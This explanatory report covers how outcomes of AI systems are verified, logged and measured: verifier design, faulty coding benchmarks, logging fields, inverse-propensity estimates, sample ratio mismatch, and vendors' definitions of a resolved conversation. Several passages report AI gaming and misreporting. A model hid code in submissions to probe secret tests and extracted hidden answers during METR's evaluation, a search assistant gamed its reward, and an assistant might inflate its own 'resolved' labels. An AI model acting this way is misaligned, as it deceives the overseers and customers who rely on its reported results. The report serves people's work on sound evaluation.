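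When choosing a target, it helps to separate claims that something exists from claims that something is absent. If the assistant claims "This customer received a £30 refund", it can attach a transaction number for a program to look up. But no attachment would prove "None of this month's replies misled a customer", which is a claim about 10,000 conversations. A firm that rewards only what the assistant can document will therefore tend to leave the harm it wants to prevent out of the target.

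### Checking the end state

A state-based verifier ignores how a system did a task and inspects the result. For its computer-use model, Tencent's team generated large numbers of practice tasks automatically. Each has an instruction, a starting state E₀ (a desktop with certain files and applications), a reference end state E* in which the task is complete, and a verifier R that inspects the state and returns 0 or 1. The team keeps a task only if

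R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

The verifier must reject the untouched starting state and accept the reference solution. Checking this takes little effort and removes verifiers that pass before the system has done anything or that reject a correct result. Meeting this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a verifier of this kind to be useful.

Suppose a customer of the invented support firm, Ms Okafor, is owed £30 for order 1182. The starting state has no refund, and the reference end state has one of £30 to her for that order. A program could use Check A, which passes if any new refund exists. It could instead use Check B, which passes only if the whole database matches the reference, apart from times and reference numbers, or Check C, which passes if there is exactly one new refund, with the right customer, order and amount.

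| End state | Correct? | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund (the starting state) | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| £30 to Ms Okafor for order 1182 (the reference) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| £30 to another customer, Mr Lund | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| £30 to Ms Okafor, with a note explaining it on her account | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |

All three checks satisfy Tencent's condition, but check A accepts a refund to the wrong person, and check B rejects a good result because of a harmless note. Check C gets all four cases right. It would miss other damage, such as a changed delivery address, so the firm would have to add a rule for each field that the assistant should leave alone.

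*UI-Mate* acknowledges that the condition shows only that the parts of a task are consistent with one another, because the reference solution and the verifier can contain the same mistake. To reduce this risk, one program builds the task and its reference solution, and another writes the verifier from the task description, without information about how the first produced the solution. The team then tests each verifier with two kinds of constructed case. A hard negative is a correct result altered to be plausible but wrong, such as the payment to Mr Lund, and the verifier should reject it. An alternative positive is a different but legitimate result, such as the refund with a note, and the verifier should accept it. The team also examines real attempts by the model, which reveal unanticipated shortcuts, and repairs or drops the tasks that fail.

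Some tasks cannot meet the condition because the right result is to leave everything as it was. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service assistants by having a language model play the customer and a program compare the final database with an annotated goal state. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable flight and get her money back, and the assistant should refuse. The correct end state is the same as the starting state, so no check on the database alone can fail one and pass the other.

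*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an assistant that did nothing passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent of its retail tasks. By comparison, Yao and colleagues had found that even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. τ-bench can also require certain text in the assistant's reply, but where that text was as trivial as "4", an assistant could pass by returning random answers or all the data it had. A firm would do better to treat the conversation as part of the end state and check that the assistant looked up the ticket and told the customer why she could not have a refund.

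### Faults in test suites

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and check that it behaves as expected. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for AI programming, uses tests that developers wrote for their own projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before the fix. The model doesn't see the tests. It succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks. To select them, software engineers screened 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, with three reviewing each.

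The screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task asked for a tool to read type hints, but the tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution failed if its author had chosen another name. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features beyond those described. One description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1 per cent of the tasks had other problems.

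The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16 per cent or so of the full 500 have faults. Failed attempts reveal tests that reject good code, but the audit was likely to miss tests that accept bad code, because those show up mainly when attempts pass.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows that passing the tests and being fit to merge were quite different outcomes for AI-written code changes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code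 that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR adds that the result does not show a fundamental limit on the models' ability, because the models, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention. The model had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

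It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4 per cent) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the flagged tasks and put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so some of those may be broken too.

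There were four main kinds of fault: tests that required unstated details, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that covered too little and so let incomplete fixes through. This last fault was the one engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1 per cent.

OpenAI's models are scored on this benchmark, so the company has an interest in blaming failures on it. But an independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, also found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the audit does not appear to count tests that are too lenient.

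The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but the audit casts doubt on part of that rise. A rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. On the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105. The models may have passed these tasks with incomplete fixes that weak tests let through, or by guessing or remembering an unstated detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the fix from the project's change history.

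### Checkable rewards that are poor proxies

Even a program that makes no mistakes can check the wrong thing. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) lists the kinds of task he worked on or considered, with the verifier for each and a rating of its "proxy gap", or how far the check can depart from the goal. A program can score nearly all of them. He rates the gap as low for maths answers and for drawing a box round an object in a picture, where the score is the overlap with the correct box. He rates it as medium for answering questions by web search, because a score for matching words can reward an imprecise answer.

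He rates the gap high for filling in web forms when the reward includes points for intermediate steps. An assistant that earns a point for each completed field can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. The gap is also high for rewards for how a system searches. Verma trained a search assistant on the sum of five program-computed scores. One measured the overlap between its answer and the correct one, another measured how far the answer drew on the pages it had retrieved, and the others penalised excessive searching, repeated queries and badly formed commands. At step 500 of training, the assistant gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 per cent of questions set aside for testing. By step 1,000, the reward during training had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exact answers had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The assistant could collect points for searching well without getting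 the answer right.

These ratings are one practitioner's judgements, based on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, and one of them looks too generous. Verma rates the gap for SWE-bench as low, but METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests. His models were probably too weak to expose the problem. The common failure he lists for SWE-bench is that every attempt at a task scores zero, and a model that almost never passes the tests has little opportunity to learn to pass them with bad code.

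## Logging what the outcome depends on

A verifier can check only recorded facts, and some of the facts it needs can be recorded only when they occur. Next year the support firm can still count the refunds it paid this March, but it won't know how likely its software was to offer a particular customer a refund unless the software logged that probability when it made the choice. Teams therefore have to decide what to log before they know every question they will want to answer.

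### Seven fields

For each action that an optimised system takes, seven fields cover most later questions. The examples come from the invented support firm.

| Field | Example | What the firm cannot work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | Customer 80417, on her phone or her laptop | Whether the same person came back |
| What the system showed or did | Reply B, which offers a refund | Which action an outcome followed |
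| Probability of that action | 0.1 | How another rule for choosing replies would have done |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 | The order of events and the delay between them |
| Software version | The model, its instructions and its settings | Whether a change in results followed a new release |
| Outcome event, with a key that joins it to the action | "Refund paid, conversation 5561" | Any success rate |
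| Failed and invalid attempts | A refund request that the database rejected | How many attempts there were |

Mistakes in these fields can move a result as much as a real improvement would. Many websites recognise a visitor by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and count her as a new person if she deletes it or changes device. In a typical month, 1,600 of the firm's customers write again within seven days. If the firm counted a tenth of them as new people, it would record 160 more conversations as silent, and the silent share would rise from 64 to 65.6 per cent with no change in the service.

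A stable identity also lets a firm track which experiments each person has already been through. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Microsoft experiment that gave some users a very bad experience. Three months later, those users had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reused the same groups of users across experiments, so a later test could have picked up the effects of the old bug. The remedy was to randomly reassign users for each experiment.

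The joining key should be unique to each interaction, so that a program can recognise two records of the same event and count them once. Wikimedia's *Beacons* describes how the logging for Page Previews, a feature that responds when a reader hovers over a link, gives each hover its own token. A bug made the Firefox browser report some pages as loading a second time when readers returned to them, and the resulting logging problems delayed the feature by about three months.

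Discarding invalid attempts can make the success rate misleading, though teams are often tempted to do it because these attempts look like technical noise. Suppose the assistant tries to issue 100 refunds, of which 60 succeed, 20 go to the wrong order and 20 fail because the request is badly formed. The success rate is 60 per cent of all attempts, or 75 per cent if the firm discards the badly formed ones. An assistant trained on the second figure could reach 100 per cent by sending a badly formed request whenever it would otherwise have got the order wrong, and no more customers would get a refund. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had this kind of problem with discarded tool calls.

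### Estimating how another policy would have done

Teams are more likely to leave out the probability field than any other. It matters because software seldom gives every case the same treatment. Suppose the invented firm has two standard replies, and its software sends A to most easy cases and B to most hard ones. After 500 easy and 500 hard cases, the log contains the following.

| Cases | Reply A: used | Reply A: solved | Reply B: used | Reply B: solved |
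|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 360 (80 per cent) | 50 | 45 (90 per cent) |
| Hard | 50 | 20 (40 per cent) | 450 | 225 (50 per cent) |
| All | 500 | 380 (76 per cent) | 500 | 270 (54 per cent) |

Reply B does better on both easy and hard cases, but its overall success rate is 22 points lower because it was sent in most of the hard cases. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. An optimiser that compared only the overall rates would switch every customer to the worse reply.

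The inverse-propensity estimate corrects for this. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each case. To estimate how a new policy π would have done on n logged cases, a program computes

V(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the case, aᵢ the reply the software sent, pᵢ the probability with which it chose that reply, and rᵢ the reward, which is 1 if the reply solved the problem and 0 if not. The term π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the same reply.

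For the policy "always send B", that probability is 1 in every case that got B and 0 in every case that got A. Easy cases had a 0.1 chance of getting B, so each one that B solved counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. Each hard case that B solved counts 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times. The estimates for the two replies are

B: (45/0.1 + 225/0.9)/1,000 = (450 + 250)/1,000 = 70 per cent

A: (360/0.9 + 20/0.1)/1,000 = (400 + 200)/1,000 = 60 per cent.

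The weighting works because an easy case had only a one in ten chance of getting B, so each one that did stands in for ten easy cases. The program doesn't need to know which cases were easy, as long as the logged probabilities are the ones the software really used. If an engineer reconstructs the field later and enters 0.5 everywhere, because each reply went to half the cases, the estimates become 380/0.5/1,000 = 76 per cent for A and 54 per cent for B, the same as the misleading raw rates.

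The firm can partly check for this mistake by adding up 1/p for the easy cases that got A. The total should be about 500, the number of easy cases. With the correct probability of 0.9, it is 450/0.9 = 500, but with 0.5 in the field it is 900. The firm has to check easy and hard cases separately, because the wrong probabilities also give the expected total over all 1,000 cases.

The estimate also cannot evaluate an action in cases where the old software never took it. If every easy case had received A, the log would not show how B does on easy cases. The firm therefore has to keep some randomness in its choices, which means giving some customers a reply that it believes is worse.

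The estimate is also noisy when a few cases carry large weights. In this example the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 8.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the software had chosen between the replies with equal probability, the standard error would have been about 5 points. Comparing the replies separately within easy and hard cases gives the same ten-point gap with a standard error of about 4 points, which is a good reason to log each case's difficulty as well as the probability.

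### Outcomes that never arrive

Some actions have no recorded outcome. Suppose the invented firm's chat software writes a closing event at the end of each conversation, and a rule uses that event to count the conversation as resolved or unresolved. Of the month's 10,000 conversations, 600 lack a closing event, and 7,050 of the other 9,400 count as resolved.

If the firm drops the 600 missing conversations, the resolution rate is 7,050/9,400, or 75 per cent. This assumes that those conversations went as well as the rest, which is doubtful if events go missing when an angry customer shuts her browser. Without any assumption about them, the firm can still calculate that the rate lies between 70.5 per cent (7,050/10,000), if none of the 600 problems was resolved, and 76.5 per cent (7,650/10,000), if all of them were.

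The distance between the limits always equals the missing share, here 6 points, and collecting more conversations with the same share of gaps doesn't narrow it. A two-point difference between two versions of the assistant would be much smaller than this uncertainty. The firm could reduce the uncertainty by having staff read a random sample of the 600 conversations with gaps. If they read 100 and find that 40 were resolved, the estimate for all 600 is 240, and the estimated overall rate becomes 7,290/10,000, or 72.9 per cent.

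Missing records distort a comparison most when one version causes more of them. lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a site about faulty experiments, describes a real test that was meant to split visitors equally between two pages. The old page recorded 9,463 visitors and 235 conversions (2.48 per cent), and the new page recorded 7,681 visitors and 193 conversions (2.51 per cent). The new page appeared slightly better, but it took about five seconds longer to load, which had interfered with the tracking. If the roughly 1,800 missing visitors had left without converting, the new page's rate would have been 193/9,463, or 2.04 per cent, about 18 per cent below the old page's.

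The site also works out the limits for a simpler case. Version A has 10,000 users. Version B has 9,000 users and 900 conversions, so about 1,000 of its users are probably missing. B's conversion rate then lies between 9 per cent, if none of the missing users converted, and 19 per cent, if all of them did. In practice such limits are often too wide to show which version is better.

### How logging changes the result

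A website usually records a click through a beacon, a small message that the browser sends to a server. The click often takes the visitor to another page, and some browsers drop unfinished messages when the visitor leaves. The site can delay the new page until the browser has sent the message, but this slows every click.

*Tracking Users' Clicks and Submits* (Kohavi, Messner and colleagues, 2010) measured this trade-off in controlled conditions. Until March 2010, several Microsoft sites waited up to two seconds for the beacon, which delayed clicks by about 400 milliseconds. Longer waits generally saved more records, except in Internet Explorer, then the most common browser family, which needed no wait. These sites had therefore been slowing down many visitors unnecessarily, although earlier research had found that delays of a few hundred milliseconds reduced revenue.

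When a change to a page also changes how many beacons arrive, an experiment can show an effect that never happened. Suppose visitors make 1,000 clicks on each of two versions, but 200 go unrecorded on the first and 100 on the second. Recorded clicks rise from 800 to 900, or 12.5 per cent, although visitors clicked equally often. Bing's engineers saw this pattern after they added code that slightly slowed each click on a search result. Users appeared to click more, but the delay had only given the beacons more time to arrive. Kohavi and colleagues' 2012 paper reports losses of over 50 per cent in some cases in Apple's Safari browser. It also reports that the apparent gain was missing in Internet Explorer, which is a way to recognise the fault.

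Browsers have since gained better ways to send beacons, but some messages are still lost. *Beaconing In Practice* reports that messages sent only as a visitor left the page arrived about 82.9 per cent of the time. In a later three-month test with about 2.5 million samples, pages that tried sending both on loading and on leaving got a message through more than 98 per cent of the time. Mobile browsers did worse than desktop ones. The newer test covered one personal website and six versions of Chrome, so other sites could see quite different losses. *Javscript fetch vs sendBeacon*, from the analytics company Clicky, shows that vendors are still adjusting their methods. Clicky removed an artificial 500-millisecond pause in 2018 and changed its sending method again in October 2025.

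Mobile apps lose records for other reasons. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Skype experiment on a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones. Several measures of call quality changed, although the experiment had nothing to do with calls. The app stored its records on the phone, sent them only over wi-fi and deleted the oldest when its storage filled up. The new notifications kept the app running a few seconds longer, so it sent more of its records. This invalidated every measure that used records from the phone, but not those that used records from Skype's servers.

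Dmitriev and colleagues recommend tracking the loss rate directly. Where a server also records the event, the firm can compare the two counts. Otherwise the app can number its records. If records 1 to 50 should have reached the server and four numbers are missing, the loss is 8 per cent. Numbering is the weaker method because a gap shows up only when a later record arrives, so it misses records lost at the end.

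### Checking the split

Randomised experiments allow a cheap test for many of these faults. Suppose a firm assigns 100,000 users to two versions with equal probability, and its log shows 50,600 users on the old version and 49,400 on the new one. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the two groups:

600²/50,000 + 600²/50,000 = 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4.

A sound experiment would give a value at least this large about 15 times in 100,000 (p ≈ 0.00015), so something other than chance has almost certainly affected who appears in the log. Experimenters call this a sample ratio mismatch.

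The number of users matters as much as the ratio. With 506 users against 494, the proportions are the same, but the statistic is only 0.144, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 70 per cent of the time. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that, with large numbers, a ratio outside 0.99 to 1.01 probably signals a serious fault, and the ratio here is 1.024. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a stricter routine, in which the company's platform withholds the results of any experiment with a p-value below 0.0005 on this test.

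Losing even about one user in a hundred can distort a result, because the missing users are often the ones the change affected most. A team at MSN, Microsoft's news portal, increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. The new version also had fewer users than expected. Some people had used the longer display so heavily that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team corrected the filter, the data showed that engagement had clearly risen.

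*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) classifies the causes of a mismatch, based on experience with over 25 products at four companies. It compares a mismatch to a fever, which can have many causes. Some causes arise at assignment, such as corrupted user identities. Others arise while the experiment runs, such as redirecting people to another page in only one version, or during log processing, such as joining records incorrectly. The analysis can also introduce a mismatch by filtering users on a condition that the new version affects. Experimenters sometimes cause one by expanding one version faster than the other or by letting users choose their version.

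About 6 per cent of Microsoft's experiments had a mismatch, and LinkedIn reported one in about 10 per cent of experiments that analysed only users who met some condition. Both companies were already working on the problem, so a firm that has never checked may well have a higher rate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. At 6 per cent, each platform would have 600 to more than 6,000 faulty experiments a year, although nobody has shown that Microsoft's rate applies elsewhere.

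Finding the cause of a mismatch takes longer than detecting it. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) notes that most causes lie outside the experimentation platform. It describes a system that looks for the date the mismatch began and for other experiments that went wrong on the same day. If the mismatch affects only users of one browser, that browser is the obvious place to look. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends testing for a mismatch at three points: when the system allocates users, when their devices activate the experiment, and when they reach the feature under test. A mismatch that first appears at activation might mean that a large configuration file failed to download.

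The experiment needs to log the last of those points in both groups. Suppose a shop tests a new box for coupon codes at checkout and analyses only the customers who saw it. Nobody on the old version saw the box, so the comparison group would be empty. The shop should instead log every visit to the checkout page on both versions and compare the customers who reached it.

Teams also often check the test every day, which raises the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a version of the test that teams can check continuously without this problem. Adaptive optimisers keep changing the share of users who get each version, and lukasvermeer.nl points out that the final counts are then not enough to work out the expected split. Adding up each user's logged probability of getting version A gives the expected number of users on A.

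Records can be faulty even when the split is balanced, because the test counts users and won't detect clicks lost from users who are still in the log. In another MSN experiment, the new version opened links in a new browser tab, and the home page's average loading time appeared to rise by 8.32 per cent. Dmitriev and colleagues traced this to a 7.8 per cent fall in the number of page loads. People on the old version had returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly, and the new version removed those fast reloads from the average. Comparing the number of page loads in each group would have revealed the fault, and the same check applies to whatever else a metric averages over.

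### Cost, consent and data-protection law

Complete logs can delay users and cost money to store, especially when conversations are long. Grigorik (2013), writing about Google's search pages, reported that a dedicated browser feature for recording clicks saved mobile users 200 to 400 milliseconds per click. To reduce storage, the invented firm could keep the short fields for every conversation and the full text for a random tenth of them. Each sampled text would then count ten times in any estimate, for the same reason that the rare easy cases did under reply B. The firm could also keep the full text of every conversation that ended in a complaint, with a weight of one, so that sampling doesn't discard rare failures.

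The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what firms can log. It requires them to collect personal data for specified purposes, to collect no more than those purposes need, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The possibility that data will be useful one day does not count as a specified purpose. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the records remain personal data for a firm that can link the codes back to people. Customers can also demand deletion in some circumstances, so it makes sense to save monthly totals that identify nobody before deleting the underlying records.

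The EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires a website to get consent before storing or reading information on a visitor's phone or computer, unless a service the visitor has asked for strictly requires it. This rule commonly covers analytics cookies. It doesn't cover a record the firm's own server makes when it issues a refund, although the GDPR still applies if the record is about an identifiable person. Server records are therefore often easier to justify as well as more reliable.

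When customers refuse consent, their outcomes are missing from the log, and they may differ from those who agree. Suppose 3,000 of the invented firm's 10,000 customers refuse to let it link their later messages to the first, and 4,900 of the other 7,000 count as resolved. The rate is 70 per cent among those who agreed, but it could be anywhere from 49 to 79 per cent for all customers. The firm should report the 70 per cent as a rate for consenting customers, and shouldn't track the others to narrow that range. In an experiment, it should ask for consent before it assigns people to versions. If it asks afterwards, more people may agree in one version than in the other, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

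### Who writes the outcome record

The simplest way to log an outcome is to have the optimised system record it. The support assistant could end each conversation by setting a field to "resolved" or "unresolved". One weakness of this approach, illustrated by Skype's lost records, is that a fault in the system can also affect the evidence about the fault. An app that crashes may never report the crash, and an assistant that misunderstands a request may mark it as resolved by mistake.

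Training an assistant on its own labels makes them less reliable. Suppose the assistant solves 600 of 1,000 problems and at first labels all of them correctly. The firm then trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each "resolved" label. Writing the label is far easier than solving a difficult billing dispute, and the learning algorithm strengthens whatever earns the reward. Without any intention to deceive, the assistant could raise the recorded rate from 60 to 100 per cent while still solving only 600 problems.

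The firm should therefore do the logging in software that the assistant cannot alter. The chat server can create the conversation's key before the assistant sends its first reply, so that an attempt that goes badly still leaves a record. The payment system can write the refund event, and the server can log later messages from the customer. The assistant should not have permission to edit these records, and staff should enter corrections as new lines to preserve the originals.

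The software that chooses the reply should fill in the probability field, because only that software has access to the probability it used. It should do so at the moment of choice, before anyone knows the outcome. The firm can then compare the logged probabilities with how often each reply was sent.

Separate records protect the log from tampering, but if the assistant had told the customer to wait ten days, the records would still show seven days without contact from the customer.

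## Writing the metric definition and measuring its errors

Even with a complete and accurate log, the support firm needs a rule for turning recorded events into a success rate. This rule, called a metric definition, should be exact enough that two programmers working separately would compute the same number. It involves seven choices.

| Choice | What the invented firm might write | What another choice would do |
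|---|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation | Counting customers would give someone who wrote nine times the same weight as someone who wrote once |
| Numerator | Conversations with no hand-off to staff and no new message from the customer | Requiring the customer's confirmation would make the number much smaller |
| Denominator | All conversations with a closing event | Leaving out hand-offs would let the assistant raise its rate by handing over hard cases |
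| Time window | Seven days after the closing event | One day would give a result sooner but miss customers who write again later |
| Exclusions | Conversations without a closing event | Any exclusion can remove more failures than successes, or the reverse |
| Aggregation | One rate for the whole month | An average of weekly rates would give a quiet week as much weight as a busy one |
| Version | Version 3, in force from 1 March | Without a version number, a new rule can look like a change in the service |

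A success rate can change substantially depending on whether it counts conversations or customers. Suppose one customer writes nine times about a fault that the assistant never fixes, and nine other customers write once each and get what they need. The assistant succeeded in 50 per cent of conversations (9 of 18) but served 90 per cent of customers well (9 of 10).

In one month, 600 of the firm's 10,000 conversations lacked a closing event (all the firm's figures are invented). That was better than a typical month, in which 6,400 conversations ended in silence. The other 9,400 records are complete, but the firm could still calculate at least four success rates from them, depending on which numerator and time window it chose.

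| Rule for success | Conversations that pass | Share of 9,400 |
|---|---|---|
| No hand-off to staff | 8,000 | 85 per cent |
| No hand-off, and no new contact within a day | 7,520 | 80 per cent |
| No hand-off, and no new contact within seven days | 7,050 | 75 per cent |
| The customer confirmed that the problem was solved | 2,350 | 25 per cent |

The service is the same in every row. Changing the denominator also changes the figure. The 7,050 silent conversations are 75 per cent of all complete records but 88 per cent of the 8,000 that the assistant finished itself.

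### How vendors count a resolved conversation

Some companies that sell support assistants charge for each resolved conversation, so the bill also depends on the metric definition. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin, its assistant, resolves. At that price, the invented firm would pay $7,920 for the month under the no-hand-off rule, $6,979.50 under the seven-day rule and $2,326.50 if only resolutions confirmed by the customer counted.

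Intercom charges for two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, she leaves without asking for more help, so her silence counts as a success. According to Intercom's documentation, this applies even if she leaves because the answer frustrated her, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person. If she later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

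Zendesk treats silence differently under the rules it introduced on 18 May 2026. If the customer has not followed up after 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the assistant dealt with the request satisfactorily. Zendesk records a positive assessment as a "verified resolution", which uses the client's prepaid allowance, and a negative one as a "contained resolution", which doesn't. SparrowDesk, another vendor, has a simpler rule. It counts and bills a resolution after 24 hours of silence following the assistant's final reply.

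Zendesk advertises that it verifies every resolution it charges for. The check should catch an assistant that answered the wrong question. Intercom's rule would miss that error if the customer gave up. But Zendesk's model evaluates only the text of the conversation, so an assistant's false claim that it issued a refund could still pass if the customer didn't notice within 72 hours.

The vendors' rules for less common cases show how much detail a definition needs. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom charges nothing, because Fin's last message was not an answer. A hand-off to staff is free if the customer asked for a person, but it costs $0.99 if Fin was following a procedure that the client had set up to end in a hand-off. Two of the documented rules are hard to reconcile. Intercom promises not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person, but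 under one setting Fin responds to that request by first asking for more information, and Intercom charges if the customer doesn't reply.

At an event in May 2025, Intercom's staff wrongly told clients that a conversation would not count if one of the clients' employees replied after Fin. Such a conversation does count unless the customer asks for more help. Intercom acknowledged the mistake after a user of its forum questioned the rule in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025).

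Confirmed and assumed resolutions are such different evidence that it helps to see them separately. Intercom offers clients a rate for each, but the average resolution rate it publishes for Fin, 67 per cent, combines them. Readers therefore can't tell how many customers confirmed that they had been helped.

Definitions also change over time. Zendesk's 2024 rules varied by channel. For a chat bot, an AI evaluation had to confirm that the response was relevant, but for some automatic email replies it was enough that nobody answered within 72 hours. Zendesk (2025) then began to count tickets from two previously excluded channels. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) describes the largest change. Until 18 May, the automated resolution rate was verified resolutions divided by all conversations. Since then, the numerator has also included contained resolutions. In an invented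 example, a client has 1,000 conversations, of which 450 end in verified resolutions and 250 in contained ones. Its rate rises from 45 to 70 per cent under the new definition, although its customers' outcomes are the same.

Zendesk told clients to expect an increase, and it is applying the new categories to conversations up to two years old. This prevents a sudden jump in the chart, but a report a client saved in April may no longer match the dashboard. If both had a version number, the client could see why they differ.

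In all these cases, the vendor writes the rule, runs the assistant and benefits from a high count. A client can check the count only by judging some of the conversations itself.

### Three time horizons for one model

Exclusions can affect a benchmark result just as much. METR measures AI models by their 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

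In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

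| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 30 pass by cheating. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (40/70) if the cheating attempts are discarded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The 40 per cent figure measures how often the model does the task as intended, and the 70 per cent figure measures how often it gets past the scoring program. The 57 per cent figure shows how well the model does when it doesn't cheat only if it cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding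 the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure values as high as 270 hours, and counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR also believes its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

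METR published new time horizon estimates for older models in January 2026, after revising its set of tasks (METR, 2026). It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, changed or removed other tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and moved to different testing software. The estimates for 14 models changed somewhat, so anyone comparing time horizons needs to know which version of the test each came from.

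### Auditing 400 conversations

A precise definition can still misclassify individual cases. To find out how often, the firm needs an audit sample, a random set of cases that people judge carefully. Suppose it draws 400 of the 9,400 complete records. Staff read each conversation, look up any refund or delivery, and telephone the customer if the records are inconclusive. They then compare their judgements with the results of the seven-day rule.

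| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule passes | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| The rule fails | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The rule passes 75 per cent of the sample, but the assistant solved 260 of the 400 problems, or 65 per cent. The standard error of the 65 per cent figure is √(0.65 × 0.35/400), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the rule's ten-point overstatement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

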